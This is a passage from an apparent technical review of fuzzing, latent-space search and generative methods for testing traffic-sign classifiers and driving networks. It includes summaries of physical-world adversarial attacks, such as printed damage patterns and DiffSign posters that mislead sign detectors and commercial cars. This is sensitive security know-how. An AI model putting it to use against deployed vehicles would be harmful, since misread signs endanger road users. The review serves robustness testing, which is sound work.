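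*DeepFeature*, the tool that Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) present in *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, instead directs the search at vulnerable activation channels. To find them, it attacks each channel c in turn with the update

x′ ← x′ + α · sign( ∇ ‖f_c(x) − f_c(x′)‖² )

where f_c is the channel's output and the gradient is taken with respect to x′. This is projected gradient descent with a different goal: it makes the output of one channel change as much as possible, without referring to the correct class. The vulnerability of a channel is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misread.

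The number of errors can depend heavily on which channel is attacked. In a small network for SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View, three attack steps on the first of six early channels caused errors on 58.85% of images. The same attack on the third channel caused errors on 3.45%. The same two channels were also strongest and weakest by a simpler score that requires no labels, the average squared change in a channel's output when the images are mutated.

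The DeepFeature fuzzer attacks the five most vulnerable channels for every seed and keeps the images that the network misclassifies. In five minutes on a small MNIST network, it produced 41,196 such images. ADAPT, a fuzzer that combines 29 measures of neuron behaviour, produced 771, and DeepMutation++, another coverage-guided tool, produced 3,071. One seed can yield five similar images, so DeepFeature's total overstates the variety. When Huang and colleagues retrained the network on equal numbers of images from each tool, its accuracy reached 93.45% with DeepFeature and 92.84% with ADAPT, so most of DeepFeature's advantage comes from speed. DeepFeature gave the best retraining result in six of eight combinations of network and dataset.

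DeepFeature still changes images only by adding bounded pixel noise, although a channel determines the direction of the noise. In a separate experiment on selecting test images, Huang and colleagues excluded gradient attacks because the images they produce do not represent real-world data. The same objection applies to their own fuzzer's images.

### AdapFuzzer and FuzzInsight

The four methods above date from 2019 to 2023, and their figures describe image classifiers that are now old. Two systems from 2026 change how the fuzzing proceeds. *AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) first selects varied seeds. It uses a separate network to convert each image into features, then repeatedly draws 20 random candidates and adds the one least similar to anything already in the queue, until the queue holds 100. A GAN then produces a perturbation for each seed, with training terms that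 reward errors, realism and small changes. A controller adjusts the weights of these terms during testing.

AdapFuzzer found more adversarial images than each of four older tools in five of six comparisons. For a CIFAR-10 network, it found 742.2 on average, while the older tools found at most 365.4. In the sixth comparison, VGG-16 on ImageNet, it found 20.5, while every other tool found more than 100. The published control rules appear to contain a mistake. When too few images cause errors, the controller increases the penalty on large perturbations, which should make errors even rarer. Dan and colleagues write that they intended the opposite.

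Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, provide the only traffic sign results among these six methods. They ran their fuzzer on GTSRB as well as on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The other five have results only for general images such as digits, clothing, animals and household objects, and none of the six has results for a steering network. (DeepTheia, a tool for lane keeping, uses activations differently, as the axes of a grid of tests.)

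FuzzInsight makes its images with ordinary transformations, including fog, rain, blur and brightness changes. It uses activations only as a criterion for keeping images in the queue. Vekariya and colleagues compared seven such criteria, each with three ways of choosing the next seed. Their own seed strategy, Equalized Sampling, limits how often the fuzzer can mutate descendants of one original image. On GTSRB, 83.10% of the available seeds led to at least one error under this strategy, compared with 65.00% under DeepHunter's.

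The sign classifier was correct on 99.69% of the original test images, yet the campaign produced 190,984 images that exposed errors. Retraining raised its score on such images from 1.13% to 77.94%, measured on images from guides that had not supplied the new training data. But the seeds came from the GTSRB test set, so the network trained on distorted copies of test images, and the images used to measure the gain may show the same signs in similar weather.

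Retraining also reduced accuracy on the original signs by at least two percentage points. For a classifier that began with an error rate of 0.31%, that means more than seven times as many misread signs, although Vekariya and colleagues describe the average change across datasets as near zero. A tester would need to weigh that loss against the gain in fog and rain.

### Does neuron coverage lead to errors?

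The case for neuron coverage comes from ordinary software testing. A fault in a line of code stays hidden if no test runs that line, so testers record how much of the code their tests have run. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and identifies the corresponding assumption for neural networks, that exploring more of a network's behaviour should make errors easier to find. Coverage is also practical because it requires no labels and testers can use it to reward progress before the first error appears.

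One weakness of the analogy is that a neuron counts as covered once a single image activates it strongly, but an error may depend on an unusual combination of neurons that other images have already activated separately. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the training images alone covered 86.44% of the neurons in one digit classifier. Finer criteria are meant to address this weakness. One divides each neuron's output range into as many as 1,500 sections and counts how many the tests reach, but it still measures each neuron separately.

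Results from the fuzzers also count against the assumption. On the three digit classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, FGSM caused 162 errors without raising neuron coverage on any of them, while DeepXplore raised coverage on all three but caused only 34 errors. On the ImageNet VGG-16 network, AdapFuzzer achieved the highest coverage of any tool (30.5%, against at most 25.4% for the others) but found the fewest adversarial images, though that count may be a misprint.

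Huang and colleagues used coverage to pick 5% of the images from an existing pool. A small MNIST network misclassified 22.6% of the images picked this way, barely more than the 21.3% for random selection. For a larger network on Fashion-MNIST, the error rate was 21.1% with coverage and 26.3% with random selection. When images were picked by DeepFeature's channel scores instead, the error rates were 84.4% on MNIST and 79.8% on Fashion-MNIST. A measure based on activations can therefore identify difficult images, even where counting active neurons does not.

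Robustness is a separate matter from the number of errors found. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, define it as accuracy on adversarial images that a fixed attack makes from a validation set. Citing earlier studies, they report that neuron coverage does not correlate with robustness and that retraining on coverage-guided images may fail to improve it. They propose using the network's loss as the guide. An image with a higher loss is a stronger test, and a second measure estimates how much further the loss could rise nearby:

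c(x) = ε · ‖∇L(x)‖₂

Here ε is the permitted distance and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. A value near zero suggests that the search has reached a peak. Retraining on images chosen with these measures increased robustness by 67.02%. Wang and colleagues report that this is 50.65% more than with DeepGini, an earlier method for prioritising test images.

Their attacks, FGSM and projected gradient descent, both work by raising the loss. This gives a guide based on loss an advantage in that comparison, and the result does not show how well coverage predicts errors in fog or rain. FuzzInsight comes closer to testing such conditions. All seven of its guides led to similar gains after retraining, so coverage-guided images can be useful for training whichever guide is used. On GTSRB, guiding the search by neuron coverage produced the lowest neuron coverage of the seven, 81.78%. The highest, 85.57%,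 came from a guide that favours images whose activations lie far from the average for their class.

Guo and colleagues list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge, along with the lack of standard evaluations. On the present evidence, high coverage is no reason to trust a sign classifier. Using neuron coverage to guide testing is also slow. Across the four datasets in FuzzInsight, a run guided by neuron coverage took almost 19 hours on average, while one guided by distance from the class average took just over two hours.

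## How does a search through a generative model's code produce signs that are misread?

An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. A generative model can describe a traffic sign with far fewer numbers, and most combinations of those numbers decode to something recognisable. A tester can therefore search these numbers, called the latent code, instead of the pixels, and use the decoder to produce the images. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) does this for GTSRB with a code of 16 numbers. The design addresses the difficulty, in an earlier system called SINVAD, of knowing the correct label for a generated image.

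### SINVAD and images between two classes

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, trained variational autoencoders on handwritten digits and on house numbers, then searched the codes with a genetic algorithm. This kind of search keeps a population of candidate codes, combines and slightly mutates them, and retains the best. A candidate image i, made from a seed i₀, receives the score

f(i) = ∞ if N(i) = N(i₀), and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise

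where N is the classifier's answer and E is the encoder. Lower scores are better, so the search looks for the image closest to the seed, in code, that the classifier puts in a different class. It needs only the classifier's answers and no gradients.

SINVAD's code has to record which digit an image shows as well as how someone wrote it. The search can therefore turn a 4 gradually into a 9 and stop where the classifier changes its answer, and one published result could be either digit. In the follow-up *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) asked people to rate how strongly real images, SINVAD's images and images from two pixel attacks resembled each of two candidate classes. SINVAD's images were the most confusing in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters.

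Kang and colleagues take this ambiguity as evidence that the search stays among realistic images, because pixel noise can mislead a classifier while leaving the digit obvious to a person. But the ambiguity is a drawback for a tester who needs a known correct answer, because if people cannot decide between 4 and 9, the classifier has not clearly made a mistake.

Ambiguous images can still help locate bad training data. Kang and colleagues mixed the labels of pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1, then counted how often the search turned one digit into the other. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, this success rate had a correlation of 0.877 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary test error.

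### A code that leaves out the class

Speth and colleagues keep the class out of the search by using a conditional variational autoencoder. For each of 16 coordinates, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws the code from them:

z = μ + σ ⊙ η, with η drawn from a standard normal distribution

The symbol ⊙ means that the multiplication goes coordinate by coordinate. The decoder receives z together with ten further numbers that represent the class. The usual training penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution is, for one coordinate,

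½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and the coordinate then holds no information about the image. Any information the encoder stores there raises the penalty. Since the decoder already receives the class, training favours using the 16 coordinates for features that vary within a class, such as brightness, blur and size.

To test stop signs, the tester sets the class to "stop" and searches only over z. The intended answer stays "stop" however far the search goes, but the decoder may generate a poor image of a stop sign. The model has 4 million parameters, and Speth and colleagues trained it in about 50 minutes on one graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

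### The search, step by step

The search begins with a random code z, each coordinate of which comes from a uniform distribution between −s and s. A shift δ starts at zero and then changes n times:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇L( f(G(z + δ, c)), c ) ), −ε, ε )

Here c is the class, G the decoder, f the classifier under test and L its loss, and the gradient is with respect to δ. Clipping keeps every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε. The search is projected gradient descent on the code. The gradient passes back through both the classifier and the decoder, so the tester needs access to the internals of both. The default settings are s = 1, α = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and n = 20. The search takes all n steps even if the classifier errs earlier, and the decoder then generates the final image from z + δ.

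Each coordinate moves by 0.05 per step, however steep the gradient is. If a coordinate starts at 0.30 and every step increases it, after ten steps it has moved by 0.5, to 0.80. No coordinate can move further than that in ten steps, so limiting the distance from the starting value to 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 allows the same codes. After 20 steps, the coordinate is still at 0.80 with the 0.5 limit, but has reached 1.05 with the 0.75 limit and 1.30 with the 1.0 limit.

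The failure rates on GTSRB follow this arithmetic. Speth and colleagues generated 8,600 images for each combination of settings:

| Bound ε | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46.6% | 49.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.50 | 67.3% | 75.9% | 78.4% |
| 0.75 | 67.2% | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| 1.00 | 67.5% | 90.9% | 96.6% |

The three rates of about 67% differ only because each run drew new random codes. With a bound of 0.25, a coordinate can reach its limit in five steps, so further steps add little.

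Speth and colleagues conclude that the search can use fewer than 20 steps without finding fewer failures. Their results support this only for the tightest bound. With ε = 0.5, going from ten steps to twenty raises the failure rate by almost nine percentage points, even though ten steps are enough to reach the bound. This is probably because the gradient for some coordinates changes direction during the search, so those coordinates need more steps to settle.

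The starting range s matters too. With s = 0, every search starts from the code of all zeros, the centre of the latent space, and the classifier correctly reads the sign generated from that code for all 43 classes. The search then has no randomness, so each class yields the same image every time, and the failure rate is the share of classes whose image is misread. With a bound of 0.5, which lets each coordinate shift by at most 0.5, the classifier misreads the resulting sign for 28 of the 43 classes (65.1%).

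### How often the classifiers failed

With the default settings, Speth and colleagues generated 86,000 images, 2,000 for each class, in about seven minutes. Over repeated runs, a plain convolutional classifier misread 75.9% of the images from the search and 7.8% of those from random codes. For a stronger classifier, which also learns to crop and straighten the sign, the rates were 44.2% and 1.7%.

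The plain classifier is weak by GTSRB's standards, scoring 89.1% on the real test images, so it misreads more than one in ten before any search begins. The stronger classifier scores 98.9% on those images, which makes its 44.2% failure rate under the search more informative than the plain classifier's.

The random baseline also makes the search look more effective than it is, because the random codes lie between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, while the search can push a coordinate out to 1.5. When Speth and colleagues drew random codes from the full range of −1.5 to 1.5, the plain classifier misread 18.1% of the images. Compared with that figure, the gradient search raises the failure rate about fourfold rather than tenfold.

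The abstract reports up to a 75-fold improvement over random codes, but this figure comes from handwritten digits, where the search raised one classifier's failure rate from 0.32% to 23.86%. For the two sign classifiers, the factors are about 10 and 25. Speth and colleagues infer that the method is especially efficient on well-trained networks. But the factors are large mainly because random codes seldom cause errors in such networks, and the search succeeded less often against the stronger sign classifier than against the weaker one.

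Gradients save a lot of time. An earlier method by Byun and colleagues searched a similar code with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidates move through the space, guided by the best points found so far. It measured the classifier's uncertainty by running the classifier repeatedly. According to Speth and colleagues, this method took nearly an hour for 10,000 images of digits, while their gradient-based method took less than 30 seconds.

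### Why some signs fail more than others

The plain classifier's failure rate varied widely by sign. It misread 2.6% of the "no entry" images, 15.8% of the stop signs and 99.9% of the "bicycles crossing" images (1,997 of 2,000). Speth and colleagues note that the no entry and stop signs have colours and shapes that set them apart from all the others. They also note that the classifier tends to fail more often on classes with few training images. GTSRB has 1,110 training images of no entry signs and 270 of bicycles crossing.

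A sign's design seems to affect its failure rate more than the number of training images does. Stop and "wild animals crossing" have 780 training images each, yet their failure rates were 15.8% and 97.4%. The animal sign shares its red-edged triangle with more than a dozen other warning signs, so the classifier has to rely on the small picture in the middle. The 50 km/h limit has 2,250 training images, more than any other class, but it differs from other speed limits only in its digits, and its failure rate was 88.6%. "Go straight or left", a blue disc with white arrows, has only 210 training images, but its failure rate was lower, at 56.8%.

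The decoder may also contribute to the misreadings. It learned to draw bicycle signs from the same few images, and a blurred bicycle inside a triangle looks much like a blurred pedestrian. If a person could not read the image either, the fault lies in the image, not the classifier. Speth and colleagues do not report having people check the images, so the rate of 99.9% may partly measure how hard the sign is to draw.

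### Grouping the failures and finding a planted fault

Tens of thousands of failing images are too many to inspect, so Speth and colleagues group them by their codes. They take the images for which the classifier gives the correct class a low probability and apply HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves isolated points unassigned. An engineer can then decode a group's average code into an image that shows what its members have in common.

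To check whether such groups lead to real faults, Speth and colleagues planted a fault. They summed the brightness of a 12-pixel border around each training image and gave brighter sums a higher chance of a wrong label. The chance rose from zero at 4,770 to certainty at 6,770, so an image that scored 5,770 had an even chance. With these thresholds, about 10% of the training images matched the fault. Other thresholds gave four more faulty classifiers, with between 2% and 30% of the images affected.

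For the "no passing" sign and the classifier with the 30% fault, about 1,000 of 2,000 images from random codes had bright borders, compared with about 1,200 with the search. The search does move towards the planted fault, but the rise from 50% to 60% is modest. This classifier's accuracy on real test images had also fallen to 59.1%, so any tester would already know something was wrong.

The groups give clearer evidence. Speth and colleagues averaged the codes of random images with bright borders to get a reference point for the fault. They then measured the distance from this point to the centre of each group, defined as the largest difference in any one coordinate. For the original classifier, all three groups were more than 1.09 away. For the classifier with the 10% fault, a group of 385 images was only 0.41 away, and its centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings.

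However, this test was favourable because Speth and colleagues chose brightness after seeing that the autoencoder encoded it and that the original classifier's failures formed groups based on it. In practice, a tester has no reference point and must recognise the fault by looking at the decoded centre. This is easy for a bright border but might be hard for a fault that involves several properties.

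### Grouping real failures with SAFE

An engineer can also group failures without generating any images. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which starts from real test images that the network got wrong and needs no access to the network itself. VGG-16, a version of CAGFuzz's VGG-19 classifier with fewer layers, turns each image into 512 features. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduces these to 256. DBSCAN, the algorithm that HDBSCAN extends, then forms groups where enough images lie within a set distance of each other.

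One of the six networks evaluated was a traffic sign classifier with 81.65% accuracy, which misread 2,317 test images. Over ten training runs, SAFE produced a median of nine groups. An engineer who looks at five images from each group would see 45 images, or about 2% of the errors. Five images per group appear to be enough. In a study with 19 doctoral students, 89% correctly identified what a group had in common from five images and 74% did so from fifteen, though the difference was not statistically significant. That study used images of faces and eyes, which are probably easier to describe than small differences between signs.

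SAFE also uses the groups to choose new training images. For the sign classifier, it selected 597 images close to the groups, and retraining raised accuracy to 93.47%. Retraining on randomly selected images raised it to 92.73%, so most of the gain came from having more data, and using the groups added about 0.7 percentage points. The groups are mainly useful for diagnosis, but Attaoui and colleagues could not measure how good the diagnosis was for signs. They judged the groups for faces and eyes by the simulator settings used to produce the images, and the sign photographs have no such record.

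In a later comparison, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by planting the causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera. They tested 99 combinations of features and grouping methods on six networks, one of which predicted steering angles. In the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a group shared one cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The single best combination used features from a pretrained classifier, although autoencoder codes were also tested. This suggests that the best code for generating an image is not necessarily the best for explaining failures.

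SAFE uses real images, so they don't need to be checked for validity, but it can only group mistakes the classifier makes on the test set. The stronger of the two GTSRB classifiers in Speth and colleagues' study makes only about 140 mistakes on more than 12,000 test images, which leaves little to group in most of the 43 classes. A generator can supply thousands of failures for each class, and its codes can be turned back into images.

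### Blur, and signs the decoder has never seen

Speth and colleagues also tried CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs. Every reconstruction was blurred, so they could not test a classifier on this dataset. They attribute the blur to current conditional autoencoders, which in their experience do poorly on datasets with many classes and fine structure.

Blur can cause errors without any search. Kang and colleagues (2024) measured this with a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It scored 67.4% on the original photographs, 59.5% after a very deep autoencoder had encoded and decoded them, and 32.6% after a simple autoencoder had done the same.

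On GTSRB, the stronger classifier misread only 1.7% of the signs from random codes, so the decoder evidently draws most of them well enough to be read. But blur raises the classifier's loss, so a search that follows the loss may lead to the codes that decode worst. The search starts about 2.3 from the centre and moves by at most 2, so its codes are not unusually far out for a 16-dimensional standard normal distribution, where a typical code lies about 4 from the centre. They could still lie in a direction that few training images occupy.

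The decoder is also limited to what it has learned. Speth and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal failures involving anything absent from the training data or the code. GTSRB includes dark images, but none filmed at night, so searching this code reveals little about how a classifier reads signs at night. They recommend combining the method with tests that experts design.

### Keeping the codes near the centre

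One way to make generated images more realistic is to pull their codes towards the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this for StyleGAN2, a type of GAN that first converts its random code into an intermediate code w. The adjustment, known as truncation, is

w′ = w̄ + ψ (w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average code and ψ lies between 0 and 1. If the average of a coordinate is 0 and its value is 1.5, then ψ = 0.6 reduces it to 0.9.

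On handwritten digits, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 failing images (44%) as valid without truncation and 20 of 25 (80%) with truncation at ψ = 0.6. At ψ = 0.5, the share fell to 68%. Truncation at 0.6 also made the images more alike, reducing a measure of their average visual difference from 0.194 to 0.152. An adaptive version lowers ψ for each seed only until the image passes an automatic check. It produced 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, while the fixed setting of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. With 25 images per setting, the exact best value of ψ is uncertain, and the experiments did not include traffic signs.

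The result is still relevant to the sign search. Because the average is zero, halving the starting range s from 1 to 0.5 is the same as applying ψ = 0.5 to every starting code. In Speth and colleagues' experiments, this lowered the failure rate only from 75.9% to 68.5%. A tester could therefore start closer to the centre and find almost as many failures, though nobody has yet measured whether the resulting signs are easier for people to read.

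### Choosing a direction

Speth and colleagues use the gradient to set the direction of the search. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, which instead moves the code of a seed image towards the codes of images from other classes. LATTE divides the line between the two codes into ten segments, moves at most five segments along it, and replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes before decoding. Each test takes one move and no gradients, so LATTE also works on a network whose internals are inaccessible.

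With the same search budget on one digit classifier, LATTE found 2,982 failures, compared with 322 for SINVAD and 2,451 for Mimicry, a search based on StyleGAN. LATTE was also the fastest, and its images stayed closest to their seeds, as measured by a separate vision network. But it counts any change in the predicted class as a failure, and a code halfway between a 4 and a 9 may decode to a digit that is no longer clearly a 4. Duan and colleagues accept that such changes are not definite errors. A code halfway between a 30 and an 80 speed limit sign would have the same problem. The separate class input in Speth and colleagues' model is meant to avoid this.

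Because the gradient search on GTSRB shifts all 16 coordinates at once, it also cannot show which change caused a sign to be misread. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses gradients only to shortlist the StyleGAN channels that most affect the classifier's answer, then changes one channel at a time. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, classifies the altered feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. In the paper's example, a network that detects glasses sometimes changed its answer when only the eyebrows or the sunlight differed. The channels are not perfectly separate, so a change to the glasses may also slightly alter the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues ignore such side effects when the main change is clearly relevant.

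## How are features that people can name, such as damage or colour, turned into tests?

Some methods start with a property that people can name, such as damage, dirt or the colour of the vehicle ahead, because engineers can then see how to fix the failures they find. If a classifier fails when a sign's red paint has faded, for example, an engineer can collect photographs of faded signs and train on them. It is much harder to know what to fix when the engineer learns only that the classifier fails when one coordinate of a latent code rises by 0.5.

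### Learning what damage looks like

AdvWT (Adversarial Wear and Tear) generates images of damaged traffic signs and searches for damage that makes a classifier misidentify them. Seong Tae Kim of Kyung Hee University and Hong Joo Lee of Seoul National University of Science and Technology led the work, according to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. For *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator needed only the labels "damaged" and "clean", so nobody had to mark the rust or photograph the same sign before and after rusting.

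They used these pictures to train StarGAN-v2, a GAN that translates images from one group to another. Its encoder E reduces a picture to a style code s, and its generator G redraws a sign x in the style s. The generator applies the style by adjusting the mean and spread of each activation channel, as Xu and colleagues did in their style attack. Two of the seven terms in the training loss help to separate the damage from the sign:

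‖s − E(G(x, s))‖₁ and ‖x − G(G(x, s), E(x))‖₁

The first term is small when the redrawn sign shows the damage the code describes. The second term is small when redrawing the result in the original style brings back the original sign. A generator that turned a 50 into an 80 while adding rust would have trouble recovering the 50, so the second term discourages such changes.

The search starts from a random damage code s and runs for up to 15 rounds. In each round it draws 30 new codes, with every coordinate between

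s − α|s| and s + α|s|

and runs the classifier on the 30 resulting signs. The factor α grows from 0.1 to 1.5. A coordinate of 0.4 can therefore vary only between 0.36 and 0.44 in the first round, while an α of 1.5 would let it vary between −0.2 and 1.0. The search stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise, the next round starts from the code that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The tester needs these confidences but no gradients.

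Irshad and colleagues attacked eight classifiers on two small datasets. Their success rate averaged 91.41% on Hybrid, which has 14 sign classes, and 93.32% on GTSRB-HQ, a selection of the better images from ten GTSRB classes. The strongest of three other attacks, which simulates reflected light, averaged 86.51% and 85.36% respectively.

These rates depend on how much damage the search may add, and Irshad and colleagues set the upper limit on α so that about 98% of attacks would succeed on the test set. The rates also don't measure how often worn signs cause errors on the road. Harmful damage seems to exist for almost every sign, but in a separate experiment, a classifier with ordinary training correctly read 90.1% of real damaged signs.

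To measure transfer, Irshad and colleagues searched for damage that misled one classifier and tested the resulting signs on the other seven. On average, about half of the signs also misled the other classifiers on Hybrid, and about a third did on GTSRB-HQ. AdvWT transferred better than competing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. For a tester, good transfer may mean that the networks share a weakness or that the damage made the sign hard for anyone to read.

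In one study, 32 participants rated how realistic signs looked on a scale from 1 to 5. AdvWT's signs averaged 3.66, real signs 4.17 and signs with simulated laser beams 2.17. Participants did not have to say which sign they saw, and a sign could look natural even if its digits had rusted away, so the ratings don't show whether people could still recognise AdvWT's signs.

For the physical test, Irshad and colleagues printed a clean and a damaged version of a 50 km/h sign and photographed both with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. The classifier misread the damaged print in the published examples, so the effect can survive printing and a change of viewpoint. The researchers give no success rate, and a print reproduces the look of rust but not the way a real rusty surface reflects light.

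### Wear with separate controls

AdvWT's code mixes fading, cracks, dirt and corrosion, so we can't tell which of them caused a failure. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) controls fading and dirt separately. It starts with a clean drawing of a sign, fades each colour by a chosen amount and adds a grey mask where dirt, scratches or old stickers should appear. A GAN trained on more than 200 worn signs turns this drawing into a realistic surface. A 3D renderer then mounts the sign on a pole, lights the scene and simulates the camera. The resulting dataset has 105,500 images in 211 classes and records the randomly chosen scene and camera settings for each image.

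A tester can use such a renderer to keep the sign, light and camera fixed while adding dirt in steps until the classifier fails. Since only the dirt has changed, it must be the cause, and the tester can compare how much dirt it takes to make different networks fail. This is seldom possible with ordinary photographs, because a dirty sign and a clean one usually also differ in age, place and lighting.

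Sielemann and colleagues demonstrated the procedure with motion blur instead of wear. They statistically certified the robustness of a network trained on GTSRB, using a score based on how often it gave the correct class. The score fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with moderate blur and 0.84 with strong blur. They also estimated how much each pixel contributed to the network's classification. The share contributed by pixels on the sign fell from 0.74 to 0.58, so the network was relying more on the background.

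The rendered signs are realistic enough for training. A network trained only on them classified 98.3% of real GTSRB images correctly, against 99.9% for one trained on GTSRB. The reverse result matters more for testing, and there the GTSRB network classified only 89.4% of the rendered signs correctly. Some of its errors may reveal real weaknesses and others may come from the rendering, but the score does not show which are which. Sielemann and colleagues accept that test data must meet a higher standard than training data, because errors on rendered signs have to predict errors on real ones. Their GAN also does not distinguish between types of dirt and damage, so a tester can ask for more dirt but not specifically for more rust.

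### Pictures that a detector mistakes for signs

DiffSign produces the opposite error. It makes a picture that people do not take for a traffic sign but a detector does, such as an octagon with a ghost painted on it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, steer a text-to-image diffusion model by minimising the sum of two losses:

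L = Lₛ + λ · L_d

The detection loss L_d falls as the detector's confidence in the chosen sign rises. The similarity loss Lₛ falls as the picture comes closer to a text description of what it should show, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, measures the similarity. The description leaves out the features people use to recognise the sign, such as the word "STOP".

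Both losses are necessary. Without the detection loss, the success rate for stop signs was 0.9%. Without the similarity loss, it was 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", so detecting a sign in them was not clearly a mistake. The similarity loss therefore helps to keep "no sign" as the test's correct answer.

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of video frames overall, but in only 47.8% of frames for the stop sign at night. The attack also succeeded in 97% of runs on two commercial cars.

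Earlier attacks that optimise individual pixels have been criticised for producing visible noise and overfitting to one detector. In a simulated comparison on stop signs, a pixel method called SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed against, but at most 20.4% on any of seven others. Its average over all eight was 17.0%, compared with 82.7% for DiffSign. This is good evidence that SIB overfits, but results for one method don't show that every pixel attack does.

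Ma and colleagues also removed features of the stop sign one at a time. Without the text, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of cases and the detector did in 82%. The figures were 28% and 69% without the colour, and 35% and 62% without the shape. They conclude that people depend most on the text, while detectors depend more on shape and colour. An engineer could, for example, train the detector to rely more on the lettering. But Ma and colleagues made only three pictures for each variant and optimised all of them to mislead the detector, which still reported a stop sign 54% of the time when every feature was missing. The evidence that the detector differs from people is therefore stronger than the evidence about which features matter most to the detector.

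### Tests written from a requirement

A driving network can respond acceptably to a scene in many ways, whereas a sign has only one correct class, so *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tests driving networks against written requirements. One requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The "if" part is the precondition, and the part after "shall" is the postcondition. The requirement comes from Virginia's driving code but covers fewer situations and demands less, so any network that violates it also violates the law.

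RBT4DNN selects the training images that satisfy a precondition, fine-tunes a text-to-image model on them and generates new images of the same kind. Each test then checks the network's output against the postcondition, so nobody has to record the correct output for each image. Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and simulated driving, automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images met their precondition. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements.

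Some of these failures came from invalid tests. One requirement was that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 failures of this requirement, and all 30 images showed a vehicle closer than that. The false positive rate they report, 11.3%, is a share of all the tests for this requirement; among the inspected failures, the rate was 100%. The generator had apparently not learned the distance. After they removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that test was invalid too.

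Another requirement was that the car should slow down when its lane has a red or yellow light. The failing images did show red lights, but far down the road. A developer might add a maximum distance to the requirement instead of changing the network.

### Changing only what should not matter

Because RBT4DNN generates each scene afresh, a failing image may differ from a passing one in many ways. Its successor, SeFaR, starts with an image on which the network meets the requirement and edits a feature that the requirement does not mention. The strict relation N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)) would count slightly gentler braking as a failure, so Mozumder and colleagues use a weaker one. Write P(x) if image x satisfies the precondition and Q(y) if output y satisfies the postcondition. For every image x and every feature f that is irrelevant to P, they require

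(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))) ⇒ (P(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ Q(N(Δ(x, f))))

where ⇒ means "if … then". If the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited one. Suppose that a car is close ahead and the network's acceleration output is −0.3. If painting the car green changes the output to −0.1, the network passes, but if the output becomes +0.1, it fails. If the edit accidentally removes the car, the precondition no longer holds and the test does not count.

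An engineer arranges the features that are irrelevant to the requirement in trees. In the driving example, the vehicle in front has a type (truck, bus or sedan) and a colour (black, green or blue), and each list has an open place for features nobody has thought of. The engineer must leave out any feature the requirement depends on. For example, a test can turn a bus into a sedan if the requirement is about keeping a distance, but not if it is about stopped school buses.

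The search works down the tree in rounds:

1. For each requirement, SeFaR takes 100 images on which the network behaves correctly. A diffusion model edits each one ten times per feature, under an instruction to leave everything else alone.
2. The network runs on the 1,000 edited images, and SeFaR keeps those that violate the postcondition.
3. A vision-language model compares each failing image with its original and describes the change in words. SeFaR groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "Blue" and "Dark Blue".
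4. The largest groups become the features to edit in the next round.

The further round is important because a change that is common among failures may not have caused them. The group for blue covered 69% of the image pairs, possibly because the editing model often turns cars blue. When SeFaR changed the vehicle to blue, 11.3% of tests failed, compared with 39.7% for green. Changing it to a truck caused 10.5% to fail. Changing it to a green truck caused 25.5% to fail, which is lower than for green alone, so the effects do not add up.

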